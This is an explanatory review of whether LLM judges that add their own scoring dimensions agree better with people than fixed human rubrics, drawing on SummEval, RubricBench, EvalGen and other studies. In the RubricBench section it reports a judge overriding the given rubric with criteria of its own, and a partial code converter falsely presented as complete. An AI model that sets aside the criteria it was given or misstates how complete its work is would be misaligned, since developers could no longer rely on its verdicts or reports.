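# Do extra dimensions added by an LLM judge improve on a fixed human rubric?

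## How an LLM judge scores text on several dimensions

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges to grade summaries, chatbot replies, legal opinions and research reports because human raters are slow and expensive, and no simple program can check whether a summary reads well or an explanation leaves something out. Most judges work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check. The judge scores each criterion on a scale or answers it with yes or no. A broad criterion scored on a scale, such as coherence or clarity, is called a dimension.

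LLM judges often score qualities that the human rubric does not contain, such as engagement. These added dimensions might capture something readers care about that the rubric's writers forgot. They might also be noise, or count the same property twice. The difference matters because developers use these scores to rank and train models.

Rubrics for LLM judges are fairly new. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how early evaluation relied mostly on one overall score, which revealed little about why a model did well or badly. Researchers then began to write out the criteria. The survey distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions independently, and atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes/no checks.

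### What goes into the prompt?

A judge prompt usually contains the original question or task, the text to grade, the rubric and instructions for formatting the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives simple templates for three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one answer, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a model answer, which helps with factual questions that the judge might get wrong on its own. With the pointwise template, the judge gives a single score for all three qualities, so the user can't see how it weighed them.

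Other prompts are stricter. The one in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has the judge score a single attribute from 0 to 4 and instructs it to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". This wording is meant to stop the judge from adding its own dimensions.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric-based judging, allows three types of criterion. A binary criterion is either met or unmet. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. A nominal criterion has unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long".

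A developer also has to decide whether to show the judge the whole rubric at once or make a separate call to the model for each criterion. With separate calls, three judges and four criteria require twelve calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats separate calls as the primary method because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a text influences the scores for separate dimensions. Psychologists documented the effect in human ratings as early as 1920, and later work found related effects in LLM judges.

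### How do the scores become a total?

The usual method is a weighted average. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses pass/fail criteria and weights that human annotators assign:

total = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and w is the weight. If three criteria have weights of 3, 1 and 1, a report that passes only the first two gets 4/5, or 0.8. Autorubric also allows negative weights, which subtract points for specified faults. For dimensions scored from 1 to 5, the arithmetic is the same, except that y is the score.

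Take two answers, X and Y, and a fixed rubric with two dimensions, accuracy and completeness:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

X wins because it scores higher on accuracy and the same on completeness. It would win under any weights that count accuracy.

Many comparisons are less clear. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Each answer passes a different two of the four pass/fail criteria, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner without weights. If the first answer's two criteria carry 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

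LLM judges often name a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, the exact criterion results for 1,345 such conflicts and told them not to pick a side, but the models still picked one in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both display orders, it chose the one that had won more criteria. If judges behave as though they count criteria, an extra criterion acts as an extra vote. This may be less of a problem for newer systems, since the three models in a follow-up test with reasoning enabled disobeyed the instruction in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

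### SummEval, a fixed human rubric

A fixed human rubric is a list of criteria that people write before scoring and that stays the same for every judge. A widely used one comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, a collection of human ratings of machine-written news summaries. It has four dimensions, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Coherence: the sentences together form a well-organised whole and build on one another.
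- Consistency: the summary contains only statements that the source article supports.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and free of formatting problems.
- Relevance: the summary selects the important content and leaves out redundant or excess information.

Sixteen summarization systems each summarized the same 100 articles, which makes 1,600 summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every one of them.

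One article was about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. A summary of it was factually correct but had the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, which is how the rubric should work. The crowd workers gave it between 2.8 and 3.2 on all four dimensions. Fabbri and colleagues found that the crowd ratings were similarly uniform overall and suspected that the overall quality of a summary had influenced its separate scores (a halo effect).

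SummEval's experts did not agree easily either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed their large disagreements while seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The two groups' average scores had a correlation close to zero, so whether a judge agrees with humans on SummEval depends heavily on which group it is compared with.

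### Where do extra dimensions come from?

An LLM judge can write its own rubric before it scores anything. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge*. Each model received a description of the task, in some runs with example texts. It wrote a set of criteria, each with a name, a description and a scale, and then a short instruction for scoring each one. It then applied the criteria to the texts and returned its reasoning and a score. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. For summaries of biomedical papers, the human rubric covers readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness. GPT-4o's list included engagement and terminology use, which have no obvious counterpart in the human rubric, and clarity, which may just be another name for readability.

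Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Support Vector Rubrics* that this way of making rubrics is increasingly common and that the resulting rubrics tend to default to generic dimensions such as clarity and completeness.

A judge can also add criteria while reasoning, even when it has been given a human rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two answers about hydration met every rubric item, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration of its own.

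A developer can also request more sub-scores. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a judge prompt with four sub-scores, each from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. For answers X and Y, that would add clarity and conciseness to the original two. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, also includes clarity in its rubric for short questions, along with result correctness, legal knowledge and subsumption (applying a rule to the facts). These lists are as fixed as SummEval's, so a dimension on them counts as added only in comparison with a human rubric that lacks it.

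### How do researchers measure agreement with people?

A human label is the rating or preference that people gave, and several measures compare a judge with it.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. If people give three texts 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the Pearson correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every text one point too high. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. If the judge gives 1, 2 and 5 instead, Spearman is still 1 but Pearson drops to 0.96. In BenGER's longer rubric, seven dimensions carry 90 of the 100 points, and those seven alone rank the systems exactly as the full rubric does (Spearman 1.00).

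Real judges agree much less with human ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate the SummEval summaries on the four human dimensions. They estimated the quality of each summary once from the human ratings and once from the models' ratings, adjusting for strict and lenient raters. The two estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.372 and a Spearman correlation of 0.371. The Spearman correlation rose to 0.688 when they used only the expert raters and the seven larger models. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

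Kappa measures agreement on categories, corrected for chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. If each had passed 90% at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items with a kappa of 0.76, which implies chance agreement of only about 55%. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on all 400 items for one question, but kappa was undefined because every answer fell into one category, which makes chance agreement 100%.

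The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores on a scale. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the raters. The common version that penalises a constant gap between raters gives the generous judge above (2, 3 and 4 against 1, 2 and 3) an ICC of 0.67 instead of 1. Averaging the scores of several judges raises the ICC. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, the ICC under a detailed rubric was 0.38 for a single judge and 0.76 for the average of five.

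The measured level of agreement can depend a lot on the statistic used. When Siro and colleagues had several models score the fluency of chatbot replies, the ICC was 0.81, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.40. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5.

Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the answer that humans labeled as better. Random guessing scores 50% on average, but a judge can score lower if a benchmark includes pairs chosen to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues selected many of RubricBench's 1,147 pairs because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% on RubricBench.

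### Why is the question hard to test?

A dimension added by the judge usually has no human scores. SummEval, for example, has human scores only for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. If a judge adds engagement and gives a summary 2 out of 5, there is no human engagement score to compare it with. The same is true of the datasets that Siro and colleagues used, because their human scores cover only each dataset's own attributes.

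Researchers therefore fall back on an overall judgment, meaning one score or preference for the whole text, and compare it with the judge's total before and after dimensions are added. DEER, for example, collected two ratings from domain experts for each of 45 reports, then had five LLM judges grade the reports with increasingly elaborate instructions. The judges' scores correlated fairly well with the experts' when the instructions asked only for overall quality, and also when they listed broad dimensions. Splitting the dimensions into many fine-grained items lowered both the Pearson and Spearman correlations. Adding task-specific guidance from experts then produced the highest correlation. The evidence is modest because there were only 45 reports, and the best-performing instructions included human guidance.

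This kind of comparison cannot easily distinguish a bad dimension from a good one that is given too much weight. The result also depends on what people had in mind when they gave the overall label. If they preferred X to Y for its accuracy, a judge that adds engagement and chooses Y is counted as wrong, even if it scored engagement well.

Agreement between judges is no substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubric without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings.

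The direct remedy would be to collect human scores for the added dimension. This costs money, and people may not be able to tell the dimensions apart. In earlier experiments for *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, annotators using SummEval's four criteria agreed at a rate of about zero and seemed to struggle with the subtle differences between the criteria. The researchers kept coherence and consistency and dropped the other two.

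## The case for keeping to a fixed human rubric

The simplest argument for a fixed human rubric is that developers mostly score text to compare things, such as this month's model with last month's, and the comparison only works if every text is scored on the same criteria. Supporters also argue that people who know a task are better than a model at deciding what counts, and that a judge allowed to choose its own criteria tends to add ones that are easy to see, such as formatting or the use of a particular tool. The main evidence for these two claims comes from RubricBench, where judges did far better with human criteria than with their own.

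### Why do scores stay comparable?

Suppose two judges score answer X from the earlier example, and both give it 5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness. One then adds engagement and gives it 2, while the other adds clarity and gives it 5. Their averages are 3.7 and 4.7. Anyone who sees only the averages will think the judges disagree about X, although they agree on everything they both scored. The same gap appears when a single judge adds engagement in March and clarity in June.

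The meaning an LLM judge gives a criterion can also shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the criteria or the model used as the judge. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this rubric execution drift in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. In their system, an LLM turns the human rubric into a detailed checklist once, and the judge uses that checklist unchanged for every text in the task. The judge must cite passages as evidence, and a last step fits its scores to the human scale using 200 texts that people have already scored.

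On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 with direct scoring to 0.71 with the locked checklist. Agreement here is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a set of summaries judged by Llama 3.1 8B, however, the method reached 0.21, while a rival checklist method reached 0.26. Part of the gain comes from fitting the scores to human ones, which the rival methods didn't do in the main comparison, though control experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that this doesn't explain all of it.

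A fixed rubric only helps if the judge's verdict depends on it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes how to check this by fitting a regression that predicts a judge's overall verdict from its own criterion scores. These scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A developer who wants comparable scores should therefore calculate the total from the criterion scores instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict.

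A judge can become more consistent without a human rubric. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges lack a stable standard across contexts, and that writing their own rubrics made their judgments more consistent. But Chen and colleagues conclude from the results of Siro and colleagues that generated rubrics are consistent within one model and differ between models. So a self-written rubric may make one judge more consistent without making its scores comparable with another judge's.

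### The RubricBench experiment

Zhang and colleagues released RubricBench in March 2026 to measure how much it matters who writes the criteria. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing datasets and cover general chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding, and safety.

For every question, two annotators independently wrote a list of yes/no criteria. A senior reviewer merged the lists and kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on. A finished rubric has 2 to 10 items, usually 4 to 6. The annotators saw only the instruction, not the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. They also included requirements the user had left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

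Each judge then compared the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The model and its settings stayed the same throughout. The table gives preference accuracy in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
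| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own, a difference Zhang and colleagues call the rubric gap. All seven judges did score higher with self-generated rubrics than with no rubric, by an average of 5.7 points, but that average falls to 3.5 points without DeepSeek-v3.2.

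Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap came from judges applying their own rubrics badly by having two people judge 100 of the pairs. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% respectively on the same pairs. People using Gemini's criteria did much worse than Gemini did using human criteria, which is good evidence that the criteria were the main problem.

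Human criteria also did better in later experiments. Sun and colleagues reran RubricBench in June 2026, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. In November, *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on 230 of the pairs. The judge scored 75.1% with human rubrics and 47.1% with rubrics that another model had written from the question alone.

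### What do models put in their own rubrics?

Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with those from five published methods for generating rubrics. A separate LLM checked whether each generated criterion matched a human one. To match, the two had to test the same requirement with about the same scope, so "is the explanation detailed?" would not match "does it mention concept X?".

| Method | Criteria per question | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria without a match |
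|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

About 11 of OpenRubric's 15 criteria match nothing on the human list, and the rubric still misses half of that list. If every criterion counted equally, the unmatched ones would decide most comparisons. CheckEval recovered the most human criteria, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated and human rubrics on other benchmarks, covering health questions and research tasks, and found little overlap in wording and only moderate similarity in meaning.

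The wrong criteria can reverse a verdict, as one coding question shows. A user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". No short program can do this. The human rubric therefore required the responder to admit that covering every case is unrealistic, state which queries the code supports and which it leaves out, and implement the supported queries.

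The model's rubric included "all cases" as a requirement, along with a specific parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. Checking whether code imports a library is much easier than noticing that the request is impossible.

Answer A was a partial converter presented as complete. Answer B explained that a complete converter was infeasible and proposed a limited version. B wins under the human rubric because A fails for misleading the user, but A wins under the model's rubric because it passes the implementation checklist and B fails for being incomplete.

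The generated rubric failed in a similar way on a question about savings. The user asked what 120,000 would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a figure.

The most extreme results came from the safety questions, where the better answer is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer in 25.3% of these pairs with OpenRubric's generated criteria and in 91.3% with human criteria. When one user asked for explicit content about a real person, the generated checklist required the requested details, so a refusal failed.

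### Do more criteria help?

Zhang and colleagues found that giving models more chances to find criteria their rubrics had missed didn't help. When they sampled 32 rubrics per question instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. When the models revised their rubrics over two rounds, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

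Both models scored higher when given more human criteria. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Even two randomly chosen human criteria led to higher scores than a complete generated rubric.

Each human criterion seems to add information about which answer is better, so a rubric gains from including more of them, and these results don't support keeping rubrics short. A dimension added by an LLM judge should also help if it adds the same kind of information. The generated criteria mostly didn't add that information, and drawing extra samples produced more criteria like them.

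### What happens when a judge adds to a human rubric?

Judges sometimes add their own criteria even when given a human rubric. In the earlier hydration case, the judge broke the tie by calling B "marginally superior" because it fitted better with healthy hydration practices.

Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure, and it shows how a criterion the developer neither listed nor approved can decide a verdict. But the rubric had no rule for ties, and the judge's instructions allowed only A or B. The two answers had identical results, so changing the weights wouldn't have helped, and the judge had to guess or use something outside the rubric. The developer could have prevented this by allowing ties or writing a tie-break rule.

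A clearer example of harm comes from a programming question about spacing planets apart in a game. The rubric required a complete replacement for one function. Answer A supplied one, while Answer B gave only a patch and a separate alternative, so the rubric favoured A. The judge noted that B failed the requirement but chose B anyway because it rated B's diagnosis and explanation higher, which the rubric did not list as criteria.

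Pan and colleagues recommend that a judge declare any trade-off it uses when the rubric doesn't determine a winner. This makes the extra premise visible, so a developer can reject it or apply it to every text. The verdict is still less safe than one that follows from the rubric. In their test on human criterion scores, the disagreement rate was 3.9% for pairs that only a declared trade-off could decide, compared with 0.9% for pairs that needed no trade-off.

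A judge can also misapply a human rubric. Zhang and colleagues' list of failures includes the SQL question again, this time with the human rubric. One answer didn't compile. The other compiled but had only comments where the conversion code should have been, and the judge chose it because it compiled. Mistakes like this are one reason accuracy with human rubrics levels off at about 85%. Some of the remaining errors may come from problems in the human rubrics and labels.

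### Does RubricBench overstate the gap?

It probably does, at least for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues chose many pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long. They also kept pairs on which LLM judges had made at least two kinds of reasoning error. These choices explain the scores of about 40% without a rubric.

The same selection can widen the rubric gap. Suppose a generated rubric includes "well structured" and "thorough". In a typical pair, the better answer may well be the more thorough one, so these criteria do little harm or even help. In a pair chosen because the worse answer looks more thorough, they favour the worse answer. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of generating rubrics on RubricBench. The methods scored only 52% to 60%, even after pairs with nearly equal scores were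 left out. They attribute the low figures to the examples having been chosen to be difficult.

Deng and colleagues also tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Human rubrics beat those generated from the question alone by 16 points there, compared with 28 on RubricBench. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks measure accuracy differently, with ties counted as errors on HealthBench. The team's method, which reuses criteria from old human rubrics, came within 4 points of the human rubrics on HealthBench.

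The wording of the prompt matters as well. In their published prompt, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write a checklist for whether an answer strictly follows every directive in the instruction. Such a checklist will reward compliance with harmful requests, which may explain much of the poor result on safety. In the rerun by Sun and colleagues, judges with self-generated rubrics scored about 50% on the safety pairs, still far below the 92.5% with human rubrics but about twice Gemini-3-Flash's 25.3%. The published prompt also includes a category for style and quality, so it's hard to tell how many of the superficial criteria came from the model's own tendencies and how many from the prompt.

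#### Are unmatched criteria wrong?

Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion. The name is misleading, since a sensible criterion can fail to match if it's broader than the human version or if the annotators didn't think of it. The senior reviewer also dropped any criterion without consensus, so a good criterion that only one annotator wrote could disappear from the human list. If a model later proposed that criterion, it would count as a hallucination.

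Their own data suggest that most unmatched criteria weren't irrelevant. They had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each of 732 generated criteria and 574 human ones was to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The 17.9% is far below the 54% to 76% of generated criteria that had no match. Generated criteria were more likely to be rigid without being necessary (13.7% against 8.4%). This supports the claim that models prefer superficial requirements, but the difference is modest.

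A closer match to the human list also doesn't guarantee better judging. CaRG, one of the methods Deng and colleagues tested, builds rubrics from a pool of reusable dimensions. Its criteria matched the human ones less well than criteria generated from the question alone, but the judge was more accurate with them (50.9% against 47.1%). Deng and colleagues infer that the human rubric may omit useful criteria. A difference of about four points on 230 pairs is weak evidence, though it fits the ratings from Claude.

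#### Is a self-generated rubric better than nothing?

In the original experiment, every judge did better with a self-generated rubric than with none, but the reruns are less favourable. Across five judges, Sun and colleagues found an average score of 57.3% with self-generated rubrics and 57.4% without. GPT-4o-mini, which had gained 6.5 points in the original experiment, lost 4.3 in this rerun, mainly because its score without a rubric rose from 40.2% to 56.1%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored 60.3% with its own rubric and 61.1% without. Deng and colleagues also found almost no difference, with 47.1% for generated rubrics and 47.0% for none.

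On easier material, self-generated rubrics can lower a judge's accuracy. Sun and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks for reward models, which score answers during training. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own, and Chen and colleagues report a similar fall for GPT-4o on the benchmark JudgeBench. This strengthens the case against letting a judge write the whole rubric, since using no rubric takes less compute and is often at least as accurate.

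#### Must people write the criteria?

Sun and colleagues nearly matched the performance of human rubrics without asking anyone to write one. They had an LLM look at pairs of answers with known preferences and propose criteria that separated the better answer from the worse. They then learned which criteria to use for each kind of question and how to weight them. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below its score with human rubrics. Some of RubricBench's pairs come from the dataset they trained on, although they removed overlapping text first.

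This weakens the claim that only people can decide what counts. But the method is still very different from a judge that adds dimensions while grading. Its collection of criteria stays fixed after training, it selects from them based only on the question, and it has been shaped by evidence about which answers are better. A supporter of fixed rubrics could accept this and give up only the requirement that a person write each criterion.

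#### Replacing criteria and adding them

The larger problem for the fixed-rubric view is that RubricBench tests replacing the human rubric, not adding to it. In the self-generated condition, the judge worked without the human criteria, and no condition gave it the full human list plus a few dimensions of its own. A model that writes a rubric from scratch and overlooks that the request is impossible might still add something useful to a human rubric that already covers this.

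The human rubrics in RubricBench are also unusually specific, because annotators wrote a new one for each question. SummEval's rubric applies the same four dimensions to every text, and a rubric that general would not lead a judge to reward the programmer who admits that a converter can't handle all cases. The 22 to 28 points therefore measure the value of careful, question-specific human criteria. A developer who has only a short, general rubric risks less by adding dimensions and may gain more.

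## The case for letting the judge add dimensions

The strongest argument for added dimensions is that people can't list every way an answer might go wrong before they have read any answers. Someone writing a rubric for product descriptions will probably ask for accuracy and a sensible length, but may not think to penalise repeating a bad review until a model does it. An LLM judge reads every answer, so it could catch the problem the first time it appears.

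A single general rubric also can't suit every task. SummEval's four dimensions make sense for news summaries but don't cover whether code runs or whether medical advice is safe. *RubricRAG* found that LLM judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used rubrics people had written for each question than when they used coarser rubrics. But few developers can afford to have people write a rubric for every question, while a model can produce a list of criteria in seconds.

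Rubrics also go out of date, because a criterion that every model meets no longer helps to rank them. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore want rubrics that can still separate the answers of future, stronger models, whose flaws nobody has seen yet.

### Branch-Solve-Merge

An early attempt to have the judge write criteria for each question came from Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*. They argued that designing an evaluation plan by hand for every task doesn't scale. Their method has three steps:

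1. Branch: the model reads the question, but not the answers, and lists criteria with a short description of each.
2. Solve: the model scores both answers on one criterion at a time, for example from 1 to 5, with a separate call for each criterion.
3. Merge: a program adds up the scores, or the model reads them and picks a winner.

The method runs twice with the answers in opposite orders and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. For writing questions, the most common criteria included clarity, relevance, creativity and engagement. For coding questions, they included efficiency, correctness and code readability.

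Saha and colleagues tested the method on writing questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, with Llama 2 70B as the judge. The table shows the judge's agreement with human verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often it changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Method | Agreement | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria, picks a winner | 0.43 | 52% |
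| No criteria, scores each answer | 0.45 | 30% |
| Own criteria, all in one call | 0.43 | 43% |
| No criteria, majority vote of repeated judgments | 0.52 | 36% |
| Own criteria, one call each (Branch-Solve-Merge) | 0.55 | 17% |

Writing criteria and then applying them all in one call gave the same agreement as having no criteria. Taking a vote over repeated overall judgments, about as many as Branch-Solve-Merge uses, gave 0.09 of the 0.12 gain. The criteria may therefore account for only about 0.03 of the gain, although they made the judge much less sensitive to the order of the answers.

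Agreement on science and technology questions rose much more, from 0.46 to 0.72, but Saha and colleagues didn't report a voting baseline for those questions. GPT-4, a stronger judge, gained only 0.03 on the writing questions. None of these tests included a human rubric, so they show only that self-written criteria can work better than no criteria, at least for models from 2023.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

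Branch-Solve-Merge writes its criteria before the judge sees any answers, so it can't pick up qualities that only show in the answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often discover such qualities while grading. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for LLM output. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria, and the user can edit, delete or add criteria. While the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, EvalGen writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a judge prompt. It then keeps the version that best matches the user's marks.

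Nine people experienced in building LLM products used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out and describe up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each tweet.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another noticed that some outputs turned a hashtag such as #Nike into "Nike", and had to decide whether this broke the rule against hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

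People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme after reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the drift would stop if people had more time, but a single short session with nine experienced developers can't show whether they are right. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) raises a related worry that the apparent gains of systems tuned to one set of human ratings might vanish once people's standards change.

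Criteria drift is good evidence against treating the first draft of a rubric as final. It's weaker evidence for letting an LLM judge make the changes, because in this study people decided what to add. A revision can also lower the standard to fit whatever the model produces, as may have happened with the proper nouns.

A separate experiment by the same team supports keeping people in charge of the criteria. It compared EvalGen, using criteria the researchers chose, with SPADE, which writes and selects its checks without human input on the criteria. On product descriptions, SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad outputs and EvalGen's four caught 73%, while both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On notes extracted from doctor–patient calls, both tools caught a third of the bad outputs, but SPADE used five checks to EvalGen's three, and one of the extra checks was for a neutral tone.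 The experiment covered only two tasks, and the tools also select checks differently, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the criteria.

### Deriving criteria from preferences

A model can also infer criteria from preferences that people have already expressed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this using pairs of images in which the better one is labeled, and about 100 pairs were enough. Because it studies images, its results are only indirect evidence about judges of text.

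1. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, sees both images and the label. It explains the preference as a set of separate criteria that a judge can check.
2. A second call applies those criteria to the same pair. If they don't pick out the preferred image, the model revises them up to five times and then gives up. About 87% of the rubrics pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% end up discarded.
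3. A model merges the surviving rubrics into one, which the judge then uses for every comparison.

One of the merged rubrics has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy and legible text. It stays the same for every image, so this method produces a fixed rubric, although people didn't write it.

A judge that invents criteria unaided has no labels for checking whether they favour the better answer. This was the case when Sun and colleagues had judges write their own rubrics. Each judge read only the user's prompt, outlined what a strong answer should cover and how answers might fail, and wrote four to seven criteria.

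*Auto-Rubric as Reward* also tested whether generating more candidate rubrics for each labelled pair helps. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the test set was HPDv3, which contains human choices between generated images.

| Candidate rubrics per pair | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no rubric) | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

Raising the number of candidate rubrics that go into the merge from one to five added only 0.4 points, and raising it from five to twenty added another 4.2. This suggests that generating more candidates can help when labels filter out the bad ones, whereas extra sampling without labels brought no gain on RubricBench. Each candidate can contain several criteria, so the result doesn't show that a judge with twenty criteria beats a judge with one.

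Accuracy rose much more when the prompt for writing rubrics also contained human-chosen examples of preferred and rejected images, with reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 78.3% to 90.8%. Rubrics written without these examples had improved the two judges by only 3.0 and 1.7 points. No condition used the examples without a rubric, so the rubric's share of the larger gain is unknown. The examples also came from the training part of the same benchmark, which may have helped the judges match preferences specific to that benchmark.

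The criteria themselves seem to carry some useful information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.5% with a rubric from the weaker Qwen model and 79.2% with one it wrote itself, compared with 75.9% with no rubric in a separate run.

### Rubricon

Rubricon, the method that Tkachenko and colleagues developed, looks for gaps in a rubric without using human preference labels. An LLM first drafts five rubrics for a task after reading sample answers from a strong model. Rubricon keeps the draft that best separates the strong model's answers from a weaker model's, and then adds criteria in four steps:

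1. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It lists the explicit requirements in the task and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. An LLM writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes every criterion. A separate LLM call reviews this answer without seeing the rubric and lists concrete defects. Another call writes a criterion for each defect that the rubric would not penalise.
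4. An LLM writes an answer that is meant to be good and to satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewer lists what is still missing, and another call turns the omissions into criteria.

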